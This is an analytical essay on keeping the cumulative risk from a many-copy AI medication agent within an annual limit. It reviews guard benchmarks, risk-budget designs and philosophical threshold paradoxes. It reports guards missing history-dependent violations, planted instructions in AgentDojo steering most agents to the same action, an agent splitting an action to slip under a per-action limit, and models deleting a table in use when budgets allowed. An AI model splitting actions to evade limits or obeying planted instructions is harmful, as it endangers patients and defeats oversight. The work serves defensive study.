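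Nobody can add up labels such as "low" to find a patient's yearly risk. Even if "low" meant a probability of death below 1 in 100,000, the label would cover both an action with a risk of 1 in 2 billion and one with a risk of 1 in 200,000, which would use half of the patient's share for the year. A patient exposed to one action of the riskier kind every day would have about a 1 in 550 chance of dying from them within the year, although the record would label each action "low".

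Averaging can hide even a large risk. If ten dimensions have equal weight, an action that scores 1 for physical harm and 0 for everything else gets an overall score of 10 out of 100, and a developer who used only the sample table would approve it. Satta Chiris and Mishra also provide a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread across dimensions, which would be 60 out of 100 in this example. They recommend reviewing the outliers when the average is low but the spread is high.

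### Actions that are dangerous only in combination

A check that assesses each order separately would pass both the blood thinner and the painkiller from the earlier example, and a stricter limit wouldn't help if each drug were harmless alone.

The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of actions. A year's 7,300 actions form about 26.6 million pairs. If each pair had a one in a trillion chance of being a fatal combination, the pairs alone would give the patient a yearly risk of about 2.7 in 100,000, nearly three times the share. Doubling the number of actions would roughly quadruple that risk.

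Two benchmarks from 2026 measured how often guards miss dangers of this kind. A guard is a program that checks an agent's proposed actions and can block them. The agents did office and computer work, so the harms were things like leaked data, not deaths.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 workflows in which the last action breaks a company rule only because of what came before. In one, an agent prepares a review for a marketing partner. It selects the most loyal customers, exports some fields, fills in the partner's form and submits it. Submitting a form is routine, but this one combines customers' identities with their purchase histories. Each workflow also has a harmless version that ends with the same action. In the harmless version of this example, the form contains only totals for the whole group.

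An evaluator that received only the last action and its visible content detected 9% of the violations. An auditor that also worked out the state of the workflow, such as what the form now contained, who would receive it and whether anyone had approved it, detected 96%. Cong and colleagues call this 87-percentage-point difference the state-reconstruction gain. Because an auditor could get a high gain by flagging every submitted form, Cong and colleagues also measured constant-action specificity, the share of harmless twins that the auditor allowed. This was 94% for the main auditor and between 82% and 93% for four others built on different models.

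They then tested existing guards with two more measures. The outcome violation rate is the share of all workflows whose final result breaks a rule. The state-dependent residual risk is the share of the 100 history-dependent violations that the guard fails to prevent.

| Guard | Outcome violation rate | State-dependent residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 100% |
| Keyword filter | 42% | 100% |
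| Rules for each step | 10% | 100% |
| Language model judging the current action | 7% | 67% |
| Rules applied to the history | 12% | 92% |
| GuardAgent, which reasons about the history | 3% | 39% |

The rules for each step stopped none of the history-dependent violations, although an operator that looked only at the first column would think they worked well. The rules in the fifth row had access to the whole record but still missed 92%, because they included no way to determine what the earlier steps had led to.

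The benchmark probably exaggerates how often this happens in ordinary work, since Cong and colleagues wrote its cases so that the last action looks innocent. But they also audited four weeks of records from a real company's marketing agent. Only 8% of outcomes broke a rule and the agent completed 92% of its tasks, but the residual risk was 61%. Many of these violations had not yet caused harm. For example, an unsent advertising draft might contain confidential prices.

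*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that carries a compact summary of the run from one step to the next. At each step, the guard estimates the immediate danger and the danger that has built up, and it can block the action or put it on hold. The paper compares it with six other guards on SafetyDrift, a set of runs in which risk accumulates before anything goes wrong. The safety rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the guard intervened, and the false positive rate is the share of safe runs it interrupted.

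DreamGuard had a safety rate of 96.3% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. TRACES, another guard that tracks the state of the run, had the same safety rate but interrupted 33.3% of safe runs. Among the guards that mainly judge the current action, PolicyGuard caught 22.2% of unsafe runs. GuardAgent caught 88.9%, but it also interrupted two thirds of the safe ones. SafePred caught only 37% of unsafe runs, even though it predicts the consequences of actions.

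A guard that intervenes after the damage has little value, so Lin and colleagues also measured timing. DreamGuard's pre-hazard intervention recall, the share of unsafe runs in which it stepped in before the first hazardous action, was again 96.3%. Its successful interventions came an average of 3.63 steps before the hazard (mean advance steps).

These results somewhat overstate DreamGuard's performance. Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated it on other runs from SafetyDrift, though the rival guards that could be trained used the same data. All the safety and false positive rates on SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27, which suggests the test was very small. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of more immediate dangers, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 76.9% and a false positive rate of 29.4%, while a guard called AgentDoG had a similar safety rate and fewer false positives.

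If the medication agent's guard performed as well as DreamGuard did on SafetyDrift, it would still miss about 1 in 27 dangerous sequences. It would also raise about 37,000 false alarms a day if each patient's day counted as one run. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 77 pharmacists, which is at least practical. The guard could therefore be useful, but the agent itself would still have to produce very few dangerous sequences.

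### Precautions judged one action at a time

An operator can also divide the duty to reduce risk into pieces too small to require anything. The size of each piece depends on the monetary value of preventing a death. The University of Bristol's *Research review shows that safety is valued too low* gives the British government's figure, published in 2016, as £1.83 million. Rounding this up to £2 million for later inflation, the whole risk of an action at the per-action limit is worth:

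£2,000,000 × 1/100,000 ÷ 7,300 ≈ £0.0027

This is about a quarter of a penny. Even if the operator had to spend ten times the benefit on precautions, the highest ratio that HSE's guidance mentions, it would spend less than 3 pence per action to protect the patient.

Now suppose that a £50 million redesign would halve the risk of every action. Compared with the benefit to a single action, about 0.14 pence, the cost looks absurd. But across the service the redesign would prevent five deaths a year, worth £10 million. In the first year alone the cost is five times the benefit, which a regulator could already consider proportionate. If the redesign lasts ten years, the benefit is £100 million, twice the cost, and even an ordinary cost-benefit test would require it. (This leaves out the usual discounting of future benefits.)

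Applying ALARP to a single action and to the whole service gives the same result when the cost of a precaution is proportional to the number of actions. Let d be the reduction in each action's risk, V the value of preventing a death and N the number of actions during the precaution's life. If the precaution costs c per action, the ratio of cost to benefit is c/(dV) for one action and Nc/(NdV) for the service, which are equal. If the precaution has a fixed cost F, the ratio is F/(dV) for one action but F/(NdV) for the service, so the single-action test overstates the ratio by a factor of N.

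The auditor in LatentRiskBench is an example of a cost that grows with use. It cost about $0.0028 per action, or roughly a fifth of a penny. If it also halved the medication agent's risk, the comparison would be:

| Precaution | Cost ÷ benefit, one action | Cost ÷ benefit, whole service over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of every action, 0.2 pence each | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Redesign, £50 million once | 36 billion | 0.5 |

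The operator could correct the second row by spreading the redesign's cost over the 73 billion actions of those ten years, at about 0.07 pence per action. A single copy can't do this because it has no count of the actions of all the copies. It also can't order a redesign, since it can only act, refrain or ask for help. Under HSE's guidance, the operator must ask "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and then "Why have I not done it?"

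Misreading a yearly threshold as a limit per action makes this worse. An operator that compared 1.4 in a billion per action with 1 in a million per year would conclude that it didn't owe the patient even the quarter of a penny. But HSE expects operators to consider obvious, cheap measures and follow established good practice even when risks are very low. If good practice is to check a patient's kidney function before changing a dose, the operator can't skip the check because it calculates that the risk is low.

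A higher value for preventing a death wouldn't close the gap. Philip Thomas, who led the Bristol review, argues for £16 million to £22 million. The University of Bristol's *Fatal flaws in UK Government's price of a life* reports that at least eight government agencies use the official figure, so the dispute matters beyond AI. But Thomas's values would raise the quarter of a penny to only 2 or 3 pence and increase the benefit to the whole service by the same factor.

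### Two permitted acts that together exceed the threshold

Philosophers have met the same problem in a debate about absolute moral rules. Such a rule forbids a kind of act, for example killing an innocent person, however much good the act would do. But people rarely know for certain whether an act will kill someone innocent. A rule against every act with any chance of doing so would forbid driving a friend to the airport, while a rule against only those acts that are certain to do so would almost never apply. The natural compromise is to forbid an act when its probability of killing an innocent person is above some threshold t.

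Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued against this compromise with a case about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. The moral rule allows the marksman to kill a deliberate attacker but not somebody who is unaware of the danger. Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier, independently, has an 8% chance of being unaware. The marksman may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is unaware is:

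1 − 0.92² ≈ 15%

Shooting both is therefore forbidden, although each shot is allowed on its own. Lowering the threshold t doesn't help, because if two independent acts each have a probability of causing harm just below t, the probability that at least one of them does is close to 2t − t², which is greater than t for every threshold between 0 and 1.

A defender of thresholds could insist on judging each shot separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a variant of the case that makes this awkward. The marksman has only one bullet but can kill both skiers with it. That single shot has a 15% chance of killing someone innocent, so the rule forbids it, even though it allows the marksman to kill both skiers with two bullets. The same difficulty arises when the medication agent sends its 140 instructions in one message.

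*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) extends the argument to every theory on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. Thresholds violate a principle Huemer finds plausible, that if each of two acts is right whether or not one does the other, then doing both is right. He also considers criminal trials. If courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold, the chance of punishing someone innocent over millions of trials will still far exceed the threshold. If each of the medication agent's actions carried a thousandth of the threshold risk, its 7,300 actions in a year for just one patient would together carry about seven times the threshold.

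A regulator can avoid the paradox by setting a limit on annual risk and using the per-action limit only to meet it. The regulator then has no reason to call an action acceptable merely because its own risk is small. But someone still has to decide whose actions count towards the annual total, and the philosophers' replies differ on this.

### Replies, and what a copy would need to know

One reply applies the threshold to a whole sequence of acts, so that an act is permissible only if its risk, combined with the risk from earlier acts, stays within the threshold. Huemer objects that this would forbid almost any criminal justice system. The rule also has odd results whether or not other people's acts count. If they do, each conviction makes the standard of proof stricter for every later jury. If only a juror's own acts count, the standard depends on who is on the jury, and someone who once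 helped convict a defendant whose guilt was doubtful would need stronger evidence the next time.

The objection is weaker for the medication agent. Its sequence covers one patient and one year, so other patients' risks don't use up the allowance. It also seems reasonable for an agent to become more careful with a patient who has already faced several risky dose changes. A copy of the agent can follow this rule for its own actions if it keeps a record of them. But when the surgery, the clinic and the care home each run a copy for the same patient, each copy would need the records of the other two.

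According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Smith and Jackson by applying the threshold to each person who might be wronged. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than an 8% risk of being killed while unaware. An annual individual risk limit works in much the same way. This reply is the most useful to a copy that can't observe the rest of the service, because the copy can ignore the other 999,999 patients when it applies the limit.

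A limit on the risk to each person still has two gaps. First, Huemer points out that the paradox returns when several acts threaten the same person. He allows that such cases may be rarer than those involving different people, but the medication agent acts on the same patient 7,300 times a year. Second, the limit ignores how many people an act could kill. Huemer describes a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities chosen at random. A threshold of 10% per person rules out the shooting but allows the bombing, because each inhabitant faces a risk of exactly 10%. The soldier must therefore destroy a city and kill a million people. Similarly, a copy of the medication agent that considers only its own patient can't detect a fault shared by the whole service, which could harm many patients at once.

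Huemer proposes giving up absolute rules and weighing each risk by its probability. The encyclopedia also describes a proposal by Lazar and Lee-Stronach, which tries to keep something close to an absolute rule within this kind of calculation by capping the value of lesser goods. For example, if saving any number of lives could never be worth more than 100, and killing an innocent person counted as −1,000, no benefit could justify a certain killing, but a large enough benefit could justify up to a 10% risk of killing someone.

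A copy could weigh risks without knowing about other copies, provided their actions didn't interact. At £2 million per death, an action with a 1 in 10 million risk of death would carry a charge of 20 pence, and the copy would take it only if the patient gained more than that. Splitting the action into smaller ones wouldn't reduce the total charge. However, this method doesn't cap the total risk. If all 7,300 actions passed this test, the patient would gain more than £1,460 a year but face a risk seven times the public limit.

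Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects multiplying by probabilities, at least for moral theories that judge acts and not outcomes. On this view, seriously endangering a bystander is a different kind of act from exposing them to a trivial risk, and different rules apply to it. The boundary between the two is vague, so a tiny change in probability can't by itself make a forbidden act permissible. The medication agent's limit conflicts with this view because it allows an action at 1.3 in a billion and forbids one at 1.5 in a billion.

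A copy could follow rules about kinds of act without seeing what the other copies do. One such rule might forbid changing a dose without a recent kidney test, whatever the estimated risk. Such rules would catch some dangerous actions that a faulty estimate would let through, but they would still allow thousands of actions that each carry a trivial risk. Tenenbaum's account of ignorance is more helpful. A host who must not serve meat to a vegetarian, and doesn't know whether a guest is one, has to find out before cooking. Likewise, a copy that doesn't know what the care home's copy ordered yesterday should ask if it can, rather than guess a probability.

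Hansson judges a risky act by the arrangement it belongs to. In a passage that the encyclopedia quotes, he holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". No copy can judge this from one patient's file, but the health service can, because it knows how many patients the agent helps, how the risk is spread among them and which other systems they use. It would have to make this judgement before switching the copies on, and then give each copy a limit and a way to learn what the others have done to the same patient.

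## Keeping a running account of risk

A copy of an AI agent that can learn what other copies have done to its patient can use a risk account instead of comparing each action with a fixed limit. A risk account is a running record of the risk already imposed on the patient that year. Before each new action, a program estimates the action's probability of killing the patient, adds it to the year's total, and allows the action only if the new total is within the patient's share.

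Such an account is easier to follow in units of a one-in-a-billion chance of death. The medication agent's share of 1 in 100,000 is then 10,000 units a year, and its per-action limit is about 1.4 units. With an account, the agent could use 100 units on each of ten risky dose changes and still have 9,000 left for everything else. Nobody has to predict the number of actions, and the agent gains nothing by splitting an action into smaller steps, as it did with the sedative. If every risk estimate is correct and reflects the agent's earlier actions, the patient's yearly risk from the agent can't exceed the total recorded.

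### The reserve procedure

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, designed an account of this kind for companies that run many agents. It counts the money that would still be lost after every possible refund and cancellation. In their example, a company has 50 purchasing agents, each handling one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. Then a supplier's price alert gives all 50 agents a good reason to buy at the same time.

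The agents don't price their own actions. A separate registry identifies the type of action from the tool the agent called and the form of the request, so an agent can't pass off a final payment as refundable. If the registry can't identify an action, it charges the price of the most expensive type that could match. The program then follows these steps:

1. It takes the proposed action and a list of the accounts that must cover it: the agent's own, the account of the larger job the agent is working on, and the company's.
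2. It gets the charge, c, from a pricing service, which considers the circumstances and a chosen confidence level.
3. It treats all the remaining steps as a single operation that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise two agents could read the same balance and both spend it.
4. It goes through the accounts one at a time.
5. In each account, it adds the amount reserved for pending actions, the amount committed to completed ones, and c. If the sum is more than the account's budget, it refuses the action.
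6. If every account can cover the charge, it adds c to the reserved amount in each.
7. It returns a reservation number, and the agent may act.

When the action is complete, the program moves the charge from "reserved" to "committed". If someone cancels the action or reverses its effects, the charge goes back into the balance. Suppose a patient's account has 9,700 units committed and 200 reserved for an order that the pharmacy hasn't filled. A dose change with a charge of 150 units would bring the total to 10,050, which is over the limit, so the program rejects it. If the pharmacy cancels the pending order, the 200 units return to the balance and the dose change can go ahead.

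The program can also refer an action to a person for approval. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, an approval creates a separate, recorded allowance and leaves the budget unchanged, because the company chose to take the approved risk. This reasoning doesn't work for a patient, since the doctor who approves an exception isn't the person it might kill. The medication agent's exceptions should therefore count in the patient's total, even if they take it above the share.

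### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran 300 simulations of the purchasing agents, each with 1,000 time steps. An agent normally had a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing a purchase at each step, but the price alert raised this to 1 in 20 for 50 steps. The median purchase was about $15,000, of which the company could recover 75% on average. The account charged 52% of each purchase's value, enough to cover the actual loss 95% of the time.

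With only the local checks on the size and frequency of orders, every purchase passed and the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. Its average exposure was 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. With the running account, the company stayed within its tolerance in every run, and its average exposure was 0.48 times the tolerance. The average was this low because the account charged 52 cents for each dollar spent, while the average loss was 25 cents.

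| Agents | Exposure with local checks only | Exposure with the account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 × tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |
| 200 | 9.7 × tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |
| 1,000 | 48 × tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |

The figure of 48 results mostly from the set-up, which kept the tolerance at $250,000 while the number of agents grew. For an individual limit, a larger fleet corresponds to more copies acting on the same patient rather than to more patients.

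The simulation also included a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once the observed loss reaches the tolerance. It worked almost perfectly when it detected losses immediately, but when detection was delayed by 50 steps, the exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance. A circuit breaker can't protect an individual patient, because the first loss it would detect is that patient's death.

The account's main drawback was the work it refused. It allowed all the routine purchases before the alert but only 14% of those during it. After the alert, the budget was used up, so even routine purchases had to wait for the next period. Doubling the budget let more work through, but a third of the runs exceeded the tolerance. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra actions per period worked better. It restored 93% of the work after the alert and added $75,000 of recorded exposure.

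A refused purchase costs a company some profit, whereas the medication agent could kill a patient by refusing to act. If the account ran out in October, the agent might stop ordering insulin. The operator could prevent this by reserving part of the balance for essential orders. A similar measure helped in the simulation, where limiting a faulty group of agents to 60% of the budget raised the share of ordinary work that got through from 48% to 89%.

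Speed is unlikely to be a problem. The medication agent's million copies together take about 230 actions a second, and a test version of the account handled a few hundred thousand reservations a second on one computer. But that version kept everything in memory, and a real one would have to keep everyone's balance through a crash.

### Wrong prices and shared triggers

The account can guarantee only that the total charged stays within the budget. Whether the losses also stay within it depends on the amount charged for each action, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways in which those amounts could be wrong.

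| What was wrong | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Every charge was half the correct price | 32% |
| Agents passed off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| A shared trigger cut the average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same trigger, with prices corrected after 5 steps | 39% |

In the last four cases, the recorded total was still within the budget. Risk estimates that are too high are easier to notice because work stops. When the estimates were four times the correct figure, the agents could complete only 5% of the purchases by value, and an operator would soon ask why. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that uncertain estimates should err on the high side.

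Halving the charges would be worse for a patient than it was in the simulation. The correct charge there was about twice the average loss, so even half of it, 26 cents per dollar, roughly covered the average. The medication agent's account has no such margin if it records the estimated probability of death. If it recorded half the correct amounts, a patient whose account showed 10,000 units would have borne 20,000.

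The way the account measures risk would also have to change. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use what banks call value at risk, which here is the loss that an action stays below 95% of the time. An action that kills once in a billion times causes no death in 95% of cases, so the account would record no risk, however many such actions a patient went through. The medication agent's account should instead record each action's probability of death, or a cautious upper estimate of it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say that their design doesn't depend on value at risk.

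Shared triggers are the hardest problem. In the simulation, correcting the prices after ten steps of a 50-step burst was no better than never correcting them, because most of the purchases had already gone through. A common-cause failure of the medication agent could be just as fast. If the national drug database changed its units of measurement overnight, every patient's account would keep charging 1.4 units for orders that had become thousands of times more dangerous.

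Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to find out whether agents respond to a trigger in the same way. In τ-bench, where agents handle customer service requests, the task largely determined which outside actions agents took when several runs shared it. This is partly expected, since competent agents with the same task should do similar things. The evidence from AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, is more worrying. When agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction, on average 84% of them took the same outside action. The figure was still 48% for the least effective of the 35 instructions. These records show that agents act together, but not how much harm results or whether it becomes harder to reverse, so the simulation relied on assumptions about both.

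### An insurer's gate and a ceiling on current risk

*Insuring Every Action* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) treats each action as something to insure. A program quotes a price for the action and, if the budget can cover it, deducts the price and issues a token. A separate program then carries out the action. The token is valid only while the circumstances are the same as when the price was quoted. If a new kidney result arrived after the quote, the medication agent would need a new price before it could change the dose.

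When the budget is too small, the gate replaces the action with a safe default chosen in advance. For example, it records a proposed deletion without deleting anything, or turns a large payment into a draft for a person to approve. The medication agent's dose changes could become drafts for the doctor, which would be more useful to the patient than a refusal.

Chen's *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts the difference between the risk of an action and the risk of its safe default. An action safer than its default counts as zero. An order for insulin might therefore use none of the budget, because delaying it would be more dangerous, and the agent would never run out of budget for the orders its patient needs most. But the total would no longer bound the probability that the agent kills the patient, which is what the source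 share limits. An operator that counted risk this way would need a second total for that limit.

Chen's first design had a gap that resembles the sedative example. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, more than the budget of 500, so the gate blocked it. Ten coupons of $50 each needed no reserve because small payments were exempt, and all ten went through. Chen closed the gap by pricing the customer's running total, E, instead of each payment:

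reserve = 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below 50

Ten coupons then need the same 675 as the refund. But the first seven would pass before the budget ran out, so Chen also made the gate calculate how much of the budget the whole set would use before allowing any of it. The medication agent would need this rule when it replaces one drug with another. Without it, the agent could stop the old drug and then have too little budget left to start the new one.

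In a live test with three language models and two database tasks, the gate prevented all losses in the 30 runs with a budget of 500. After the first refusal, the models proposed an average of 1.0 to 2.4 more actions that would have counted against the budget. But the gate allows even the most harmful action if the remaining budget covers it. With a budget of 6,500, just enough to cover deleting a table that was still in use, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs and the third did so in two of five.

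The budget that *CENTRY* divides among data, hardware and model is instead a ceiling on the risk a system poses at present, and actions don't use it up. A system could stay just below the ceiling all year without exhausting its budget. The ceiling is useful for detecting a system that has become more dangerous, but it doesn't limit the year's total risk unless someone also limits how long the system runs.

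One of CENTRY's results does spread a probability over time. To keep the chance of breaching any ceiling below δ over T steps, it suggests allowing each of the three components a chance of δ/(3T) at each step. This resembles dividing a share by the number of actions, but the probability is of breaching a ceiling, not of a death. CENTRY also defines "excess-risk-time", which combines how far the risk went above the ceiling with how long it stayed there, so a patient exposed to a steady risk just below the ceiling would score zero. The guarantees depend on assumptions, such as accurate estimates and effective interventions, that an operator would have to verify for its own system.

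### An account for each patient

These designs count money or an abstract quantity of harm, and they count it against whoever owns or runs the agent. An annual individual limit needs a separate account for each person exposed. If the health service kept only one account for the medication agent, that account would allow ten expected deaths a year. The agent could use the whole allowance on 1,000 patients, giving each a 1 in 100 chance of dying, without exceeding the account's limit.

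The opposite problem arises when a patient deals with 30 systems from different companies. Each company could track its own risk perfectly, but nobody would have the patient's total. Chen defines the unit that shares a budget by legal entity, period, type of action and currency, and acknowledges that an operator could avoid the rule by moving actions between entities. The coupon example comes closest to what an individual limit needs because it keeps a separate total for each customer, but that total covers only one merchant.

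The reserve procedure would need little change. The list of accounts in its first step could run from the copy, to the medication agent, to the patient. Other companies' systems would have their own lower-level accounts but share the patient's account. A system that used little of the patient's risk limit would then leave more for the others, which fixed shares don't allow.

An account that records when each system acted and how much risk it added would reveal a lot about a patient's life. Regular entries from an insulin pump would show that the patient has diabetes, and entries from a driverless taxi would show when they go out. The account could store only the total and answer only yes or no, but a company could still find the balance to the nearest unit in 14 attempts by making and cancelling trial reservations of different sizes. An insurer or employer might pay for that information,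 so the account's operator would have to limit trial reservations and record who made them.

A bare total would also be too little information to calculate an action's risk correctly. A new painkiller might add 1 unit of risk or 100,000, depending on whether the patient takes a blood thinner, and the total doesn't show that. Within the health service, the medication agent and the hospital's systems could consult the same drug record, which doctors need anyway. Giving that record to a taxi company would be much harder to justify.

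Coordination is another problem. All the companies would have to measure risk on the same scale, and each would have a reason to understate the risk of its own actions. A careless or hostile system could reserve the whole balance and leave none for the insulin pump. The account would also have to be available whenever any of the systems was about to act. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that if separate computers can each draw on the same budget and compare totals later, the result is "telemetry rather than control". Some of the people exposed can't have an account at all, such as a pedestrian whom a driverless taxi can't identify.

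Fixed source shares avoid most of these problems, because a company that stays within its share doesn't need to know who the patient is or what other systems are doing. However, they waste some of the allowance. A mixture seems most practical, with fixed shares between sectors such as health and transport, and a shared patient account within health, where a common record already exists. Each health system could also reserve a small part of the account for when the connection fails.

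### Windows and resets

A yearly account does not limit how much of the year's risk the agent may take at once. On 1 January, the medication agent could take a single action with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing the patient, about 7,300 times the old per-action limit. It would then have to stop for the rest of the year. The simplest protection is to also set a maximum risk for each action, as the Australian launch rules do. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) also combines a maximum risk per action with a running budget, although its budget tracks resource costs rather than risk.

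If a calendar reset returns the balance to 10,000 units every 1 January, the agent can use one full share on 31 December and another the next day. A rolling window prevents this by counting the charges from the past 365 days. The agent can still use its whole share at once, however. A rolling window also needs a more detailed record, because the program has to remove each charge when it expires, but 365 daily totals per patient would be enough.

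Shorter periods limit sudden spending. With a separate allowance of 833 units for each calendar month, the agent could never spend more than a twelfth of the share in a day. But a very sick patient might need several risky changes in one month and none in the next. *The Irreversibility Budget* also found that an attacker can exploit resets by waiting for them. When the attacker spread a planned series of harmful actions over three periods, 72% of the actions got through.

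The operator could let the agent carry unused risk forward. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) does this for a robot planning its route. It divides the total permitted risk equally among stretches of the route and adds whatever one stretch doesn't use to the next. If the medication agent could do this without limit, it could use little risk for most of the year and still have almost its whole share available in December. Carrying risk forward also conflicts with ALARP if the operator comes to feel entitled to use the unused part.

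*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021), also about robots, offers a neater rule. It limits the risk over a period of length T to a fixed amount plus a rate multiplied by T. For the medication agent, the fixed amount could be 2,000 units and the rate about 22 units a day. If the operator applied this limit to every period, whichever day it started, the agent could use at most about 2,022 units in a day and 10,000 in a year.

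| Rule | Most the agent can spend in one day | In two days | In any 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1 share | 2 shares | 2 shares |
| Rolling year | 1 share | 1 share | 1 share |
| Calendar months, nothing carried forward | 0.08 of a share | 0.17 | 1.08 |
| Fixed amount plus a daily rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 share |

The last rule meets the annual limit and still allows extra risk in a difficult week. The size of the fixed amount is a medical question, because it depends on how much risk a patient might reasonably need to take at once.

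### Time at risk

A nuclear plant operator may need to do an unusual repair that temporarily raises the plant's risk to a level that would exceed the annual limit if it lasted all year. ONR's 2026 draft covers such periods under the heading "time at risk". It accepts them if the operator assesses and justifies them, and it excludes the ordinary changes in risk from starting, stopping and maintaining a plant.

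Under the draft, an operator shouldn't justify a risk only by its short duration, by numerical estimates, or by averaging it over a longer period. The operator also shouldn't change how often it does something just to get a lower annual figure. Inspectors should be cautious when an operator keeps extending a supposedly temporary period because the work isn't finished.

Suppose the medication agent moves a patient from one blood thinner to another over a week, at a risk of 200 units a day. The week would use 1,400 units, or 14% of the share, so a rolling account would allow it. If that rate continued for a year, the patient's risk would be 7.3 times the share. The account averages risk over a year, so under ONR's approach a sufficient balance wouldn't justify the week. The operator would have to explain why the change is necessary and why the agent should manage it instead of a doctor. The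 operator would also need precautions suited to the danger, such as daily blood tests, a plan for reversing the change, and a date by which the patient returns to normal.

ONR mentions "live" models that estimate a plant's risk from moment to moment. The medication agent could use one alongside its account, with an alarm that sounds when the daily rate of risk rises above a set level. A ceiling like CENTRY's would work well as that level. The account would show how much risk the patient has borne this year, and the alarm would alert a doctor while the risk was still high.

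### Risk the patient has already survived

By October, a patient might have borne 9,900 units of risk without being harmed. The agent then proposes a dose change that would clearly help but would add 150 units. The change is not allowed because it would take the patient's total over the annual limit, even though the patient can no longer die from most of the earlier actions. Another patient with the same illness who had accumulated less risk that year would get the new dose.

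There is a strong case for ignoring the earlier risk. That danger has passed, so the dose change can't bring it back, and refusing the change doesn't compensate the patient for it. A doctor deciding what is best for the patient now would compare only future benefits and dangers. On this view, counting past risk against the dose change is a mistake, like avoiding a short, useful drive because you drove a lot in the spring.

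But suppose the account returned to 10,000 units every morning because the patient had survived the previous day. The agent could then use a full share every day, and the patient's yearly risk would be about 1 in 270, more than 36 times the public limit, even though each day's decision would look acceptable by itself. An annual limit covers the risk of the whole year, as judged before anyone knows who will survive it, so the regulator can enforce it only by also counting the risks that did no harm.

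Some earlier actions also still pose a risk. A drug can damage the kidneys for months before anyone notices, and a wrong repeat prescription can stay in the record. The patient's survival until October is weak evidence that the earlier actions were safe, because almost everyone survives actions with such a low risk of death.

Chen's gate keeps the reserve even when no loss follows, and records the difference to help set later charges. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler return a charge when someone cancels the action or successfully reverses its effects. The two rules are compatible if the account returns a charge when the danger is removed, but not when the danger happens to cause no harm. If the pharmacy cancels an order before the patient takes the drug, the order can't harm the patient, so the account should return its charge. If the patient takes the drug and suffers no harm, the account should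 keep the charge.

A harder case is an order that a pharmacist later finds to be correct. The operator counted 1.4 units for it because it might have been wrong, so removing them seems fair. But the operator must then also raise the count for orders that turn out to be wrong. If 1 wrong order in 1,000 kills, a wrong order whose drug the patient has already taken should count as a million units, or a hundred years' share. An operator that removed units for correct orders without adding them for wrong ones would end the year with a total close to zero, however dangerous its agent was.

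The patient could still get the October dose change even if past risk counts. The balance can limit how much the agent does on its own authority, with a doctor deciding what to do once the balance runs out. The doctor would consider only the benefits and dangers ahead, and could approve the change. The 150 units for the change would still go on the patient's account, and the regulator could see how often the agent's patients needed more risk than their share allowed.

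## Estimating probabilities this small

A risk account adds up the chances that each action will kill the patient, so someone has to estimate those chances. For the medication agent, most of them must be near or below the per-action limit of 1.4 in a billion. The most direct way to check whether the agent meets that limit is to let it run and count the deaths.

### The rule of three

Suppose each action kills the patient with probability p, and the agent takes n actions without a death. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If a value of p makes this chance less than 5%, we can reject that value with 95% confidence. The boundary is where:

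e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on p after n actions with no deaths is about 3/n. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the same bound for automated cars. For 99.99% confidence, the bound is about 9.2/n.

The medication agent therefore needs about 2.2 billion actions without a death. One copy would take 300,000 years to perform that many, but the million copies together would take about 110 days.

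This is surprisingly quick, but an agent exactly at its limit would cause an average of three deaths in that time and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. An agent would need to be about four times safer than the limit to have an even chance of passing, and almost sixty times safer to have a 95% chance. In a longer trial, an agent could cause some deaths and still pass. Over a full year, an agent at its limit would cause ten deaths on average and would have only a 3% chance of causing four or fewer, so an operator that counted four deaths could still claim with 95% confidence that its agent meets the limit.

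The rule also works for patient-years, with the yearly risk in place of p. This makes it easy to see how little a small pilot can establish:

| Trial with no deaths | Patient-years | 95% upper bound on the yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients for a year | 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 patients for a year | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 patients for a year | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
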